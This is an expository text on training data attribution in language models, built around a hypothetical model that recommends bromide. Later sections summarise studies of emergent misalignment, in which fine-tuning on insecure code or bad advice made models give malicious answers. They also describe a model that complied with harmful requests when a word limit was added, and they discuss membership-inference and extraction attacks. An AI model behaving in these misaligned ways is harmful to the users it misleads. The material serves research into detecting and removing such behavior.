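Training on the same data with a different random seed produces a different model, so the investigator has to choose whether to estimate the worksheet's effect on this particular model or its average effect across seeds.

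Suppose the developer trains four models with different seeds, then repeats each run without the worksheet but with everything else unchanged. Removing the worksheet changes the loss on the bromide sentence by 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.05 nats, an average of 0.05. If the first model gave the advice, the worksheet's effect on that model was six times the average.

MAGIC estimates a training example's effect on one model, with the seed and data order fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a method that predicts only the average effect across seeds cannot explain the differences between them, however good it is. Their tests also kept the seed fixed, which put methods that aim at the average at a disadvantage. Averaging MAGIC's results over several seeds gives the average effect, but that average isn't enough to work out the effect on a particular model.

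Explaining why a released model gave a dangerous answer requires knowing the worksheet's effect on that model. A developer deciding whether to keep the worksheet in the next training run needs its average effect across seeds, because the next run will have a different seed. An effect that occurs with only one seed may also have little to do with the worksheet's content, since removing any document slightly changes every later training step.

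A training example's average influence can miss its effect on how much models vary between runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a trained model as one random draw from all the models that the same data could have produced, and removing a document as a change to that whole distribution. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. They also found handwritten digits that mainly affected the variance, and confirmed the predicted changes by retraining.

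In a hypothetical case, every model trained with a certain safety notice in the data recommends bromide in 2% of relevant conversations. Without the notice, nine models in ten never recommend it and the tenth does so in 20% of those conversations. The average is 2% either way, so a method that estimates only average effects would give the notice a score of zero, even though removing it creates a one-in-ten chance of a much more dangerous model.

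Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long enough training run. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, so it extends the result for the parabola to more realistic networks. It doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds for a model that makes one pass over its data.

### Noise in the scores and in the tests

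Random seeds also make it harder to tell whether an attribution method works. The LDS compares predictions with retrained models, and some of the variation between those models comes from their seeds rather than their data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this lowers the score. They divide the variance due to seeds by the variance due to the choice of training subset, and call the result the noise-to-signal ratio. With R training runs per subset:

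expected score = score without seed noise / √(1 + ratio / R)

The formula is for an ordinary correlation, but the rank correlation in the LDS behaves almost identically. It implies that even a perfect method would get these scores:

| Model | Noise-to-signal ratio | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, fine-tuned to classify text | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
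| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A low score can therefore come from a noisy test rather than a bad method. The image classifier probably has the highest ratio because each run started from new random parameters, while every fine-tuning run started from the same pretrained model. If so, tests of attribution in pretraining would also be noisy, and repeating them is far more expensive.

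Vary and colleagues correct for seed variance by training at least twice on each subset, estimating the variance from those runs, and subtracting it before calculating the correlation. With this correction, two runs per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-run score, and the total number of training runs fell by a factor of two to five.

Attribution scores are themselves noisy, because they usually come from one trained model, and another seed would have produced different scores. Bae and colleagues found that averaging scores from ten models greatly improved both influence functions and SOURCE. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the benefit of averaging from only two models. An investigator who has only the released model can't average, so small score differences between documents near the top of the ranking may be due to chance.

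Noise matters most for claims about one document. When Bae and colleagues removed a single training example instead of a large group, the LDS of every method fell sharply, because differences between seeds hid such a small effect. Suppose removing the worksheet raises the loss on the bromide sentence by 0.001 nats on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the effect would take 800 training runs with the worksheet and 800 without it.

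## How deduplication and regularization change the traces

So far, the chemistry worksheet has mostly been a single document with no near-copies. Real training data contains a lot of repeated text, and developers usually remove some of it, which is called deduplication. They also use regularization, a general term for training choices that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Both can change how much of the worksheet the model can recite, how easily a test can detect it, and how much the bromide advice depends on it.

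### How much copying comes from duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web text whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates. They built two stricter filters. One deletes repeats of any run of at least 50 tokens that appears in more than one document, which removed 7.18% of C4's tokens. The other removes nearly identical documents, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates, and flagged 3.04% of the documents.

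They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data:

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
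| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, the two filters had reduced copying by 90% and 93%. Models trained on the filtered data were still about as good as those trained on unfiltered data at predicting text that had no duplicates in C4.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated a million samples from two of these models. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained without repeated 50-token runs reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. In other models, they found that passages with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as passages with one.

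Deduplication had a much less consistent effect on detection. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether membership scores could tell apart passages that a model copied from its training data and new text that it generated. After deduplication, the AUCs of two scores that don't use a reference model fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of a score that does use one hardly changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. However, the models trained with and without deduplication copied different passages. The few that the model trained on deduplicated data still copied may be unusual texts that are easy to identify, so the stable AUC doesn't show that deduplication leaves the average document equally detectable.

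In the bromide case, deduplication would make the model much less likely to recite the pool-chemical notice, which distracts the investigator because it has nothing to do with the bad advice.

### Why copying rises faster than likelihood

In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the log-likelihood of a paper grew almost in proportion to its number of copies, by about 0.022 nats per token for each one. Copying can grow much faster because it depends on the probability of a whole passage. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small gain on every token multiplies:

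new probability / old probability = e^(gain per token × number of tokens)

For a 50-token passage, one copy adds 50 × 0.022 = 1.1 nats, which makes the passage about three times as likely. With 32 copies, the measured gain was 0.726 nats per token, or about 36 nats for the passage, which makes it e^36 (several quadrillion) times as likely.

Whether the model then recites the passage depends on its loss on the passage before training on it. If the loss was 2.5 nats per token, the passage's probability rises from about 1 in 10^54 to 1 in 10^39, and the model will still never produce it. If the loss was 0.75 nats per token, the same number of copies raises the probability from about 1 in 10^16 to 30%, which makes the passage easy to extract.

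This calculation is only an illustration based on averages. Real gains differ between tokens and passages, and they must shrink as the probabilities approach 1. The calculation also ignores corpus size, although the Hubble experiments found that the same number of copies causes less memorization in a larger corpus.

### Near-duplicates that filters miss

Lee and colleagues' document filter starts with a quick comparison. Let s be the number of different five-token sequences that appear in both documents, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The chance that the filter flags the pair for a closer check is:

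chance = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450

This gives 99.5% when s is 0.8, but only 30% when s is 0.7 and 1.6% when s is 0.6.

Suppose another website republishes the worksheet with one token in ten changed at random. A five-token sequence survives only if none of its tokens changed, so about 59% (0.9^5) survive. That makes s about 0.42, and the filter would flag the pair about once in 80,000 attempts. The other filter would also be unreliable, because a 100-token passage with ten random changes has less than a 1% chance of keeping an unbroken run of 50 tokens. Real edits often cluster in a few places, which makes near-duplicates easier to catch than in this example.

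The altered copies still add to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted made-up 100-token passages into the training data of four small open models, along with altered copies of each passage. They measured how well membership tests could detect the original passage, then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. For GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each altered copy was worth this much:

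| How the copy differed from the original | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs in the opposite order | 0.53 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random were worth 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacement badly damages the meaning. The other three models gave similar results for replaced tokens.

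Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits of the original. Removing repeated 50-token runs would still have left about 2,500 versions per passage within 20 edits. The researchers extrapolated these figures from a scan of 5% of the corpus. Most passages have far fewer copies, but more than 700,000 appear at least 1,000 times.

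*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that models trained on deduplicated data still memorize repeated text because a filter fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates, and because people can reasonably disagree about what a duplicate is. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that heavily filtered corpora still contain reworded templates and web pages with the same content.

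Whether two documents count as duplicates may depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no closer to its translation's gradient than to an unrelated English document's. In more capable models, a document and its translation had consistently more similar gradients, so training on either would move the parameters in a more similar direction.

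This is compatible with the finding that memorization depends on wording, because the experiments measured different things. A paraphrase can teach a model the same fact without helping it predict the exact words of the original. Shilov and colleagues also used small models and acknowledge that meaning may matter more in larger ones. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to test how translations affect the finished model, so they used exact repeats instead. If their explanation is right, ten worksheets in different words will act more like ten copies as models improve, even though no text filter would treat them as duplicates.

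### When one worksheet out of ten is enough

Suppose ten differently worded worksheets teach the bromide swap, and any one of them is enough to make the model give the bad advice:

| Worksheets removed before training | Does the model give the advice? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Any one | Yes |
| Any nine | Yes |
| All ten | No |

Each of the ten worksheets has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the effects sum to zero, even though the advice depends entirely on the group. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing an example takes away only what that example alone contributed, because the model can still learn from other examples whatever they have in common.

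Training many models on random subsets doesn't easily solve this, because a worksheet affects the advice only in subsets that leave out the other nine. If each subset contains a random half of the data, one subset in 512 leaves them out. If each contains a random tenth, 39% do (0.9^9). Smaller subsets therefore make redundant documents much easier to find, but a model trained on a tenth of the data may behave quite differently from the one that gave the advice. The linear datamodeling score has the same weakness when it uses random halves. Only one subset in 1,024 leaves out all ten worksheets, so an attribution method could get a high score without handling this case.

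Yu and colleagues tested how redundancy affects attribution by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They kept the number of facts at 50 and varied how many differently worded documents taught each one. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

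When the number of documents per fact increased from one to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Most other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. BM25, a keyword search method, did well because the invented function names were distinctive, but an investigator couldn't count on ordinary chemistry vocabulary being distinctive.

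Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. Gradient methods usually start from the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p))

The factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's score, and the score comes mostly from less relevant tokens. Extra copies and extra epochs both make the model more confident, so this probably explains some of the effect of redundancy. Longer training can also make the most relevant documents harder to find with these methods for the same reason.

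The first change was to use the negative log-odds, the loss on the right side of the equation. The second was to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document instead of all of them. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus irrelevant documents phrased like the question, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the correct documents without either change. Either change alone raised this to about a third, and both together raised it to 100%. On a separate benchmark that checks attributions by retraining, the log-odds loss alone improved three methods, by a factor of up to 4.9.

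Finding all ten worksheets would help the investigator a lot, but it wouldn't show that the advice depends on them, because the model might also have learned the swap from other sources.

### Measuring the effect of a group

Deduplicating before training can make leave-one-out effects informative again. If the developer keeps only one of the ten worksheets, removing it stops the model from giving the advice. But that worksheet then gets all the credit, even though the filter may have kept it only because of its place in the file. It would be unfair to hold its publisher responsible, because the model would have learned the same thing from any of the other nine.

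Deduplication also can't help with a model that has already finished training. The investigator can instead group documents that teach the same thing and retrain without the whole group. This measures the group's effect directly, but the result depends on how broadly the investigator searches. If the search finds only eight of the ten worksheets, retraining without them will change nothing.

Influence functions can estimate the effect of a group of training examples without retraining, usually by adding up the scores of its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that these sums correlated well with the results of retraining for many kinds of groups, even when the sums were far from the true values, but they showed mathematically that this correlation isn't guaranteed. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic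 Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), picking the documents with the highest individual scores may produce a redundant set, because this method ignores how the documents interact.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for these interactions. First, they add up the parameter shifts that influence functions predict for removing each member of the group. Call the total v. The estimated effect on the test loss is then:

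effect of removing the group ≈ sum of individual influences + ½ × vᵀ × C × v

C is the curvature of the loss on the test text, not of the training loss. The second term is large when removing different members would shift the parameters in similar directions.

For ten identical documents, the total shift is ten times as large as for one, so the first term grows tenfold and the second grows a hundredfold. Suppose that for one worksheet the first term is 0.001 nats and the second is 0.0005. For all ten, the terms are 0.010 and 0.050, for a total of 0.060 nats, while the usual sum would give only 0.010. By contrast, a simple sum exaggerates the benefit of adding two copies of a worksheet, because the first may help the model a great deal and the second very little.

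Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on six combinations of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small image network. Their estimates ranked the effects of groups substantially better than simple sums did. They then used the method to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. The Llama experiment is useful evidence about selecting data, but it doesn't test whether the method can explain a language model's behavior by removing documents.

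The correction also can't fully handle the example with ten worksheets, because it uses only the slope and curvature of the loss around the finished model. If one worksheet is enough, the loss may barely change until the last one is removed, so a calculation based on small changes would predict almost no effect. Only retraining without all ten would reliably show their combined effect.

### Weight decay

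With simple gradient descent, weight decay (the slight shrinking of every parameter at each step) is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (w/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

Weight decay adds w to the curvature in every direction, just as damping adds λ. Damping changes only the estimate, but weight decay also changes the model. If weight decay makes the worksheet's effect smaller, retraining without the worksheet will also show the smaller effect, so the estimate and the retraining result can still agree.

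Bae and colleagues trained a small network on a tenth of the MNIST digits with different amounts of weight decay. With more weight decay, all five sources of mismatch between influence estimates and retraining became smaller. They suggest that weight decay makes the loss behave more as if it had a single minimum, which the influence formula assumes. Basu and colleagues had also found that influence estimates matched retraining more closely with stronger weight decay. Both results come from small networks, so it isn't clear how much the usual amount of weight decay improves influence estimates for a large language model.

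Weight decay can also remove some of the text an investigator might hope to extract. In the Pythia models, Eichin and colleagues found that it usually reduced memorization of often-repeated passages, although it slightly helped preserve them in the largest models. A model trained with strong weight decay may therefore be better suited to influence functions but less suited to extraction.

### Early stopping

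Stopping training earlier reduces copying, but the model still copies repeated passages far more often than others. Kandpal and colleagues followed a 117-million-parameter model through training and found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often it reproduced training passages. The increase was about the same for passages with few copies and passages with many. Training for half as long would therefore cut copying by about two-thirds in both cases.

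In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a second epoch increased copying by 40% in the model trained without near-identical documents and by 22% in the one trained without repeated runs of text. It reduced copying by 18% in the model trained on the original data. They trained only one model of this size on each version of the data, so the differences between versions could be due to chance.

Developers often stop training when the model performs best on new text, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the model has already memorized some strings by then. They tried training less often on strings the model had already learned and normally on the rest. This reduced memorization, and the model learned the underlying language more evenly and often better. Most of these experiments used artificial languages, though they also found better learning on ordinary text. With this method, how often the model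 trains on a string depends on how well it has learned that string, so an investigator would need a record of which strings the developer used at each step.

Early stopping and weight decay can affect a model similarly, but early stopping makes influence functions less accurate because it widens the non-convergence gap.

### Dropout and losses that skip tokens

Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying heavily on any one of them. Eichin and colleagues found that disabling a single attention head stopped a small Pythia model from reciting most memorized passages, which suggests why dropout might reduce memorization. However, they disabled the head after training, and training with dropout might instead lead the model to store the same passages across more components. Dropout also adds randomness to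 training, so an investigator may need more runs to measure the effect of removing a document.

A more targeted approach is to leave some tokens out of the loss. The model still reads these tokens as context, but it never trains to predict them. Suppose the developer skips every fourth token, which leaves out 12 tokens of a 50-token passage. After many repetitions, the model might give a probability of 0.99 to each of the 38 tokens it trained on and 0.5 to each of the 12 it didn't:

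probability of the whole passage = 0.99^38 × 0.5^12 ≈ 0.00017

The model would reproduce the passage about once in 6,000 attempts. If it had trained on every token and gave each a probability of 0.99, it would do so about 60% of the time.

This works only if the loss skips the same tokens in every copy. If it skips different ones each time, the model will eventually train on the whole passage. Shilov and colleagues found that copies with different tokens replaced still helped models memorize the original, which suggests that models are good at combining partial copies. Near-duplicates could cause the same problem if small edits change which tokens the loss skips.

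Skipping tokens does much less to prevent detection. An attacker who knows which tokens the developer skipped can leave them out and score the other 38, where the model's loss is still unusually low. Skipping tokens also doesn't remove the worksheet's effect on the advice. The model still trains on three-quarters of the tokens, which may be enough to teach it that bromide can replace chloride.

### What differential privacy guarantees

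Unlike these methods, differential privacy limits the trace that a particular document can leave. The standard method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum before updating the parameters. The cap limits how much any example can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains.

Two numbers describe the guarantee. For any document and any possible outcome of training:

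P(outcome with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is an extra allowance, usually far below 1%.

To apply this to membership inference, let the outcome be "the test flags this document as a member". The probability of that outcome with the document in the data is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability without it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore:

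TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, no possible attack can identify more than 2.7% of members.

For comparison, the test by Banaei and colleagues detected 3.8% of members at the same false-positive rate after ordinary training with one exposure. The two numbers are close, but 3.8% is an average from one attack, and some types of document were much easier to detect. The differential privacy limit applies even to the most unusual document in the data.

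The limit also means that, ignoring δ, a positive result can multiply the odds that a document was in the training data by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, a document that had a 1% chance of membership before the test has at most a 2.7% chance afterward, and one that started at 50% has at most a 73% chance.

### How copies weaken the guarantee

The guarantee covers one example at a time. If the worksheet appears k times, comparing a model trained on all the copies with one trained on none takes k steps, each of which removes one copy. Each step can multiply the probability by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε). With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limits are:

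| Copies | Largest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

For eight copies, the formula gives 2,981%, so it rules out nothing. Applying the limit in the other direction lowers the maximum only to 99.97%. The extra allowance δ also grows with the number of copies. The guarantee therefore no longer prevents an attacker from detecting the worksheet, though an attacker may still be unable to do so.

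Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers still need to deduplicate when they train with differential privacy. Near-duplicates make this difficult, because a filter that misses seven reworded versions of the worksheet leaves its contents with almost no protection. The protection also depends on what counts as one example. A long document that fills three training examples gets a weaker guarantee, because removing the document means removing all three.

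### A limit on causal effects

The same inequality limits how much one document can change the model's behavior. If models trained without the worksheet recommend bromide in this conversation 1% of the time, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, models trained with it can do so at most 2.7% of the time. If models trained with the worksheet recommend bromide 20% of the time, the worksheet could account for most of that risk, but models trained without it would still recommend bromide at least 7.4% of the time.

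These limits apply to averages over many training runs. With the seed and noise values fixed, removing the worksheet could still change the model's answer from dangerous to safe.

The limit applies equally to useful information. If only one document contains a rare medical warning, training on it can't make the model much more likely to give that warning. Feldman argues that models sometimes need to memorize rare examples to be accurate, so the limit can also reduce accuracy.

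The limit on causal effects weakens for a group of documents, just as the limit on detection does. With thirty worksheets and ε = 1, the factor is e^30, or about 10 trillion, so the thirty together could still be entirely responsible for the bromide advice.

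## Tracing harmful behavior to fine-tuning data

Tracing behavior to fine-tuning data is easier than tracing it to pretraining data, where retraining without a whole group of documents is rarely practical. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, so an investigator can score every one. As with detection, it helps that developers often make several passes over the set and do little training afterward. Most importantly, a fine-tuning run takes little enough compute that an investigator can repeat it many times with different examples left out.

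Suppose the model never recommended bromide until the developer fine-tuned it on 6,000 health conversations. The investigator might start with the conversations that mention salts, but the examples that caused the recommendation may have nothing to do with chemistry or even health.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. The effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational,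 so vulnerable code alone wasn't enough to cause it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice in the same fields didn't produce it. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples afterward fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A short round of later training can therefore hide the behavior an investigator is trying to trace.

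Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. After training on bad advice, between 17% and 35% of a model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 after training on good advice.

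### The remove-and-retrain test

To find out which examples caused a behavior like this, researchers usually follow these steps:

1. Choose a measure of the behavior, such as the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned.
2. Score every training example by how much it seems to promote the behavior.
3. Remove the highest-scoring examples, or keep only those.
4. Retrain from the same starting model and measure the behavior again.
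5. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen examples, and compare.

The random comparison matters because removing any data also shortens training, unless the remaining examples are repeated. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

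| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 97% | 0.0% |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a simple classifier that uses them. The activation method removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but lowered the misalignment rate much more. The number of bad examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect guide to how much removing them will help.

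### Some bad advice matters more than the rest

In that test, a method could succeed just by recognizing the bad half of the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used training sets that contained only bad advice, to find out whether some of it mattered more than the rest. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions ten times each, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Scores below 3 counted as misaligned.

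Influence methods need a gradient for the behavior, and a misalignment rate doesn't directly provide one. Paulo and colleagues weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the question's average score. If three answers to a question score 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6 and the weights are +3, +2 and −5. The weights sum to zero, so anything the answers have in common, such as being in English, tends to cancel out.

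They compared this combined gradient with the gradient of each training example, using either EK-FAC or a simpler similarity measure, which worked almost as well. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. After removing 20% of the examples, they retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and data orders:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
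| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores predicted the direction of both changes. The results were similar when the researchers calculated the scores from only half of the test questions, so the method wasn't just finding examples that suited particular questions. But removing the most influential fifth of the data had only a modest effect, and the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time.

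These rates aren't comparable with those of Vetter and colleagues because many of the 44 questions ask for advice about dangerous situations. Such questions are closer to the training data than a question about ruling the world, and they produced misaligned answers most often.

Paulo and colleagues also trained on a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, yet removing EK-FAC's top 20% left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's. This seems to conflict with Rosser and Lee's results, where a language model that read the examples did far better than EK-FAC. The two studies may differ because of how much data they removed. Rosser and Lee removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so a method only had to recognize bad advice to eliminate it. The choice of examples matters more when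 most of the bad advice remains after removal.

### Training on only a few examples

Keeping only selected examples had larger effects than removing them. Training on 5% of the bad advice (295 examples) produced misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were chosen. Even a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. At 16 examples per step, 295 examples amount to only about 18 training steps.

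Training on a random 1% of the data had much less effect, but that is only about four steps, which may be too few for the model to learn much from any data. To separate the effect of the data from that of run length, Paulo and colleagues repeated the selected examples until the run was as long as the original. The most influential 1% then produced most of the original misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it. An investigator who trains briefly on a few suspicious examples and sees no effect should therefore try a longer run before ruling them out.

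An example's influence on broad misalignment also partly reflects how well it teaches the narrow task. After training on only the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset.

### No simple property explains the ranking

One of the most influential examples was advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post randomly on social media and hope for the best. One of the least influential was a recommendation that an engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginner's course. To find out why some examples were more influential than others, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate them for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but choosing training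 data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, their grader classified absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. They also compared whole datasets, which provides little evidence about how examples rank within a single dataset.

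The ranking also depended on the model. The rank correlation of the influence scores was 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for bad career or educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data was generally less effective with another model's scores than with OLMo's own. If a developer calculates influence on a different model from the one that recommended bromide, the scores will be a less reliable guide to which training examples led to the recommendation.

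### Replacing the test answer with an internal direction

An investigator who starts from one bromide answer may find training examples that share its wording rather than its harmfulness. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid this by attributing a trait instead of a particular answer. They represent the trait, such as "evil", by a direction v in the model's activations. The strength of the trait in a text is the dot product of v with the activations a:

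strength = v · a

Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the trait's strength and leaves the rest of the influence-function formula essentially unchanged. It therefore estimates how a training example changes the trait rather than the probability of a sentence.

The researchers also tested two cheaper approximations that don't need gradients:

vector filter = v · (activations on the training answer)

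projection difference = v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

Suppose one training answer has a strength of 3.0, and the model's own answer to the same question has a strength of 2.8. A second training answer, to a different question, has a strength of 1.5, and the model's own answer has a strength of −0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but projection difference ranks the second higher, by 2.0 to 0.2, because training on it would require a larger change in the model.

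Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models for one epoch on mixtures of harmless examples and either extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or incorrect math solutions. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained. In every mixture, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence changed the trait more predictably than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Both methods took about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature calculation. Projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

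The methods that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the harmful behavior, as with extreme opinions. They did much worse with math mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness for tracing emergent misalignment, because the data and the resulting behavior can look unrelated.

The vector filter did best on real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This shows that the method can help select data, but because the harm was small, it is weaker evidence that the method can explain a serious failure.

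The investigator also has to choose the right direction. If the model recommended bromide because it misunderstood chemistry, an investigator who traced the advice using an "evil" direction would find the wrong training examples.

### A harmful behavior that nobody planted

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference optimization it complied with them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

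Each example in the preference data has an accepted answer and a rejected one. The researchers calculated two differences in activations:

behavior difference = activations on the new model's answer − activations on the old model's answer

example difference = activations on the accepted answer − activations on the rejected answer

They used the earlier model's activations for both and averaged the behavior difference over 150 harmful requests. They then ranked the training examples by how closely each example's difference matched the direction of that average. The examples near the top included ones in which the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused.

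Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than the researchers achieved with a gradient method or a language model that read the examples. Those alternatives did better when the researchers removed a small number of examples. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top examples reduced harmful answers by 78%. Twenty models had generated the data, and removing all the data from four of them reduced harmful answers by 84%.

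Removing the examples tests what they contributed, while swapping also trains the model to do the opposite. A 78% reduction from swapping therefore doesn't mean the original examples caused 78% of the harmful answers.

### When removal works no better than chance

Rosser and Lee also tried to remove ordinary habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid, by filtering the training data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 conversations, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random conversations. Only about 0.2% of the conversations combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing a targeted 10% didn't make the model validate feelings any less.

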